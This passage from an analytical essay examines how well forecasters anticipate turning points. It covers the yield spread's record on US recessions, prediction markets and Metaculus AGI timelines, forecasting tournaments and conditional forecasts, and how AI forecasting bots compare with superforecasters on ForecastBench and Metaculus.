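After 1987, most of the spread's advantage over the panel came from quarters when GDP didn't fall. GDP fell in only four of the 77 quarters from 1988, so a constant forecast of 5% would have scored 0.049, about the same as the spread. The panel scored worse because it kept its forecast probability at around 20% through two long expansions. GDP had fallen in 15 of the 77 quarters before 1988, or about 20%, so the panelists may have gone on using an old base rate after recessions had become rarer. If so, they missed a trend break in how often recessions occur.

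Rudebusch and Williams report that the spread also did better than the panel in the quarters when GDP fell, but after 1987 those quarters came from only two recessions.

Economists had known about the spread's record since the late 1980s. According to Rudebusch and Williams, forecasters often acknowledged it but argued that special factors made the current signal misleading. Later tests mostly support the original result. *The Continuing Power of the Yield Spread in Forecasting Recessions* (Croushore and Marsten, 2014) found that it held after adding the 2007–09 recession and varying the sample in several ways. *Reassessing the Predictive Power of the Yield Spread for Recessions* (Coe and Vahey, 2025) extended the test to the end of 2023 and found that the spread still did relatively well at the longer horizons. *The Predictive Power of the Yield Curve across Countries and Time* (Chinn and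 Kucko, 2014) is less encouraging. It found that the yield curve's predictive power in the United States and other advanced economies weakened in the later half of the period studied, with some evidence that it recovered before the Great Recession.

### The signal after 2022

The gap between ten-year and one-year interest rates fell below zero before every US recession since 1950, according to a chart on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics. It turned negative again in 2022, as the Federal Reserve raised rates, but that looks like a false alarm because the NBER committee has not dated a recession since the one in 2020.

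Recession odds calculated from the spread were high. In a demonstration by K-Dense, a software vendor and so a weak source, a spread of −1.22 points implied a 66.8% chance of a recession by December 2024. A second model, with a spread of −0.44 points, implied 32.9%. K-Dense counts both as false alarms. That is harsh on the second, since a one-in-three chance means a recession is less likely than not. A bigger problem with the method is that two reasonable ways of measuring the spread gave such different odds.

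A recession model built by Richard Crump and Nikolay Gospodinov of the New York Fed also estimated a high chance of a US recession, at 83% at the start of 2024 and still 75% about 18 months later, according to Central Banking's *Chance of US recession lower, but still high*. They stressed that this was not an official forecast. In 2023, interest rates pointed toward a recession, as the gloomy panel did.

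The yield curve inverted in the third quarter of 2019, meaning the spread fell below zero, so a rule that predicts a recession after any inversion would have correctly predicted the 2020 recession. K-Dense's models, which convert the spread into a probability of recession, missed it. The rule's success was luck, since a pandemic caused the recession. *Predicting Recessions Using the Yield Curve*, a Boston Fed note, found that an inversion probably overstates the risk of recession when monetary policy is loose, as it was in 2019. Correcting for this would have lowered the odds before 2020, but it can't explain the false alarm after 2022, because the Federal Reserve had raised rates steeply by then.

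### Prediction markets and open platforms

Market prices and platform forecasts can change within hours of news, while the Philadelphia Fed's panelists answer once a quarter. Faster updates should help forecasters recognise a turning point quickly, but it is hard to say whether they help with recessions. Today's large platforms, such as Metaculus and Polymarket, all opened after the Great Recession and have had only one US recession to forecast, which came from a pandemic, so they have no meaningful hit rate.

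*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND, reports that the median Metaculus date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. In July 2026, Metaculus listed October 2032, so the expected wait had shrunk from about 50 years to about six. The machine learning researchers in the AI Impacts surveys also moved their date earlier, but only to 2042 by the end of 2024. Part of that gap arises because Metaculus sets a lower bar for AGI than many definitions do.

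It is not yet known whether the new date is right or a false alarm. If it is about right, the forecasts made in 2020 were off by almost four decades. The RAND review also reports that prediction markets often moved to earlier dates just after major model releases. Those forecasters responded to jumps faster than annual surveys did, but only after the jumps had happened.

Markets have a further problem with distant events, because a bet ties up money until the question resolves. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives within seven years, stakes earn no interest, and a trader can earn 4% a year elsewhere. If she thinks the chance is 50%, the contract is worth 0.50 ÷ 1.04⁷ to her, or 38 cents. A bet against AGI is worth the same, so she will bet against it only when the price is above 62 cents. She therefore has no reason to correct a price between 38 and 62 cents. A wealthy trader could also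 move the price in a market with few participants, and the RAND review warns that people with stakes in AI companies may want to.

For milestones about a year away, a forecasting platform's accuracy seems to depend heavily on who takes part. In Steinhardt's second round, the Metaculus crowd made no large errors in either direction, while Hypermind's forecasters were far off on MMLU.

### Milestones 6 to 24 months away

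RAND's review proposes frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones that resolve within 6 to 24 months. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, with researchers directing and checking it.) Organisers would track the accuracy of machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets, then give the more accurate ones more weight on distant questions. Such a tournament could also show whether people who disagree with the median forecast are usually right, which the median alone can't show.

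Choosing a deadline involves a trade-off. Suppose METR's time horizon is three hours today, and one group of forecasters expects it to double every seven months while another expects it to double every four.

| Question resolves after | Forecast, doubling every 7 months | Forecast, doubling every 4 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.4 hours | 8.5 hours | 1.6 |
| 12 months | 9.8 hours | 24 hours | 2.4 |
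| 24 months | 32 hours | 192 hours | 5.9 |

METR's margins of error are wide enough that a single result after six months could easily be consistent with both groups' forecasts. A result after two years would probably show which group was right, but by then the faster group's warning would be of little use. Asking about many different measures at six months would help, as long as one new model doesn't move them all together.

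Weighting forecasters by their record could also backfire. If the first few rounds had no jump, forecasters who extend the trend would look best, and the organisers would give less weight to those who had allowed for a jump. A tournament with short deadlines mostly measures skill at forecasting trends, unless it runs long enough to include several jumps.

### Forecasts that depend on something else

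The RAND review also argues that officials make little use of forecasts because a probability alone doesn't tell them how their decisions would change it. It recommends conditional questions, such as how AI progress would differ under different levels of investment. Conditional forecasts are also useful for turning points because a forecaster commits in advance to how much she will change her estimate if a particular sign appears, which leaves less room for slow revision.

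The superforecasters' medians in METR's pilot survey show what this adds. They were 8% for a sharp acceleration in effective compute, but 18% if AI beat human researchers on month-long projects. If one person had given both answers, they would have to satisfy:

8 = m × 18 + (1 − m) × q

Here m is the chance of the milestone and q is the percentage chance of the acceleration without it. If m is 30%, q is about 3.7%. The forecaster's estimate should then more than double if AI reaches the milestone and fall by about half if it doesn't, but the 8% alone doesn't show either change. The experts' median was almost the same with or without the milestone, so reaching it would barely change their forecast.

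Conditional forecasts are hard to check, though, because they can be scored only if the condition happens, and the conditions people most want to know about are often unlikely. If AI progress turns out to be moderate, nobody will be able to score the economists' growth forecasts for the rapid scenario.

People also have to recognise a milestone when it arrives. The RAND review suggests that governments rethink their plans if, for example, AI can complete weeks-long software projects on its own. But it also notes that AI has passed many thresholds that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, and that policy changed little because people dispute a threshold's importance when it arrives.

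### AI forecasting systems

An AI system can read the news and revise thousands of forecasts every day, so it could in principle recognise a change sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and half are generated from data series. In July 2026 the Institute said that AI had probably matched superforecasters overall, and that one system, Cassi, had ranked above them on the market questions. It cautioned that the margins of error overlapped and were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

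If the Institute is right, forecasters underestimated AI progress here too. In a survey published that February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Some superforecasters thought an early AI win would mean little, because superforecasters had answered only once, in 2024, and AI systems were answering different questions. With new AI systems tested every two weeks, one could also win by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but these are reasonable objections.

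In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) points out a more basic problem. ForecastBench includes the market price in the question, so a forecaster can score well by repeating it. In August 2026, copying that price would have scored 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where higher is better. Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, but 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than copying the price would have. ForecastBench's own test models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 for always answering 50%.

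Dominus also calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters were significantly worse than the market and that none was demonstrably better. This is a harsher test than comparing forecasters with someone who copied the market price they saw, because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer.

A system's forecasts may be close to the market price because it copies the price or because it reaches the same answer independently. Either way, if they stay close, they will change about when the market does, so the system can't give a much earlier warning. About half of the market questions also had prices within five points of 0% or 100%. A turning point would often be a case in which such a price proved wrong, and an average over hundreds of nearly settled questions shows little about those cases.

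Metaculus (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same 99 questions, which both groups answered at the same time between January and April 2026. The professionals won by 1.25 points, with a 95% interval from 2.37 points behind to 4.87 ahead, so the difference could be due to chance. A year earlier, they had won by 20 points. Nine of the ten professionals each beat every individual bot.

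The professionals gave the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but the bots made up most of the difference by scoring much higher on some of the others. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, so the widest margins tend to come when one side gave a very low probability to what happened. Some of the bots' large wins may therefore have been on surprising outcomes to which they gave higher probabilities than the professionals did. This is only a guess, because Metaculus reports results by question format, not by whether events broke with the recent past.

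Metaculus instructs its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for raising an average score, but it also makes the bots more likely to miss turning points. Bots that used it often finished in the top ten in earlier tournaments. None of them did in spring 2026, though rival bots may simply have had better research tools.

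Neither ForecastBench nor the Metaculus tournament was designed to test warnings of sudden change, and neither reports hits and false alarms for such warnings. A fair test would choose questions in advance where a sudden change was possible, include many where none happened, and compare how early human forecasts, bot forecasts and market prices shifted.
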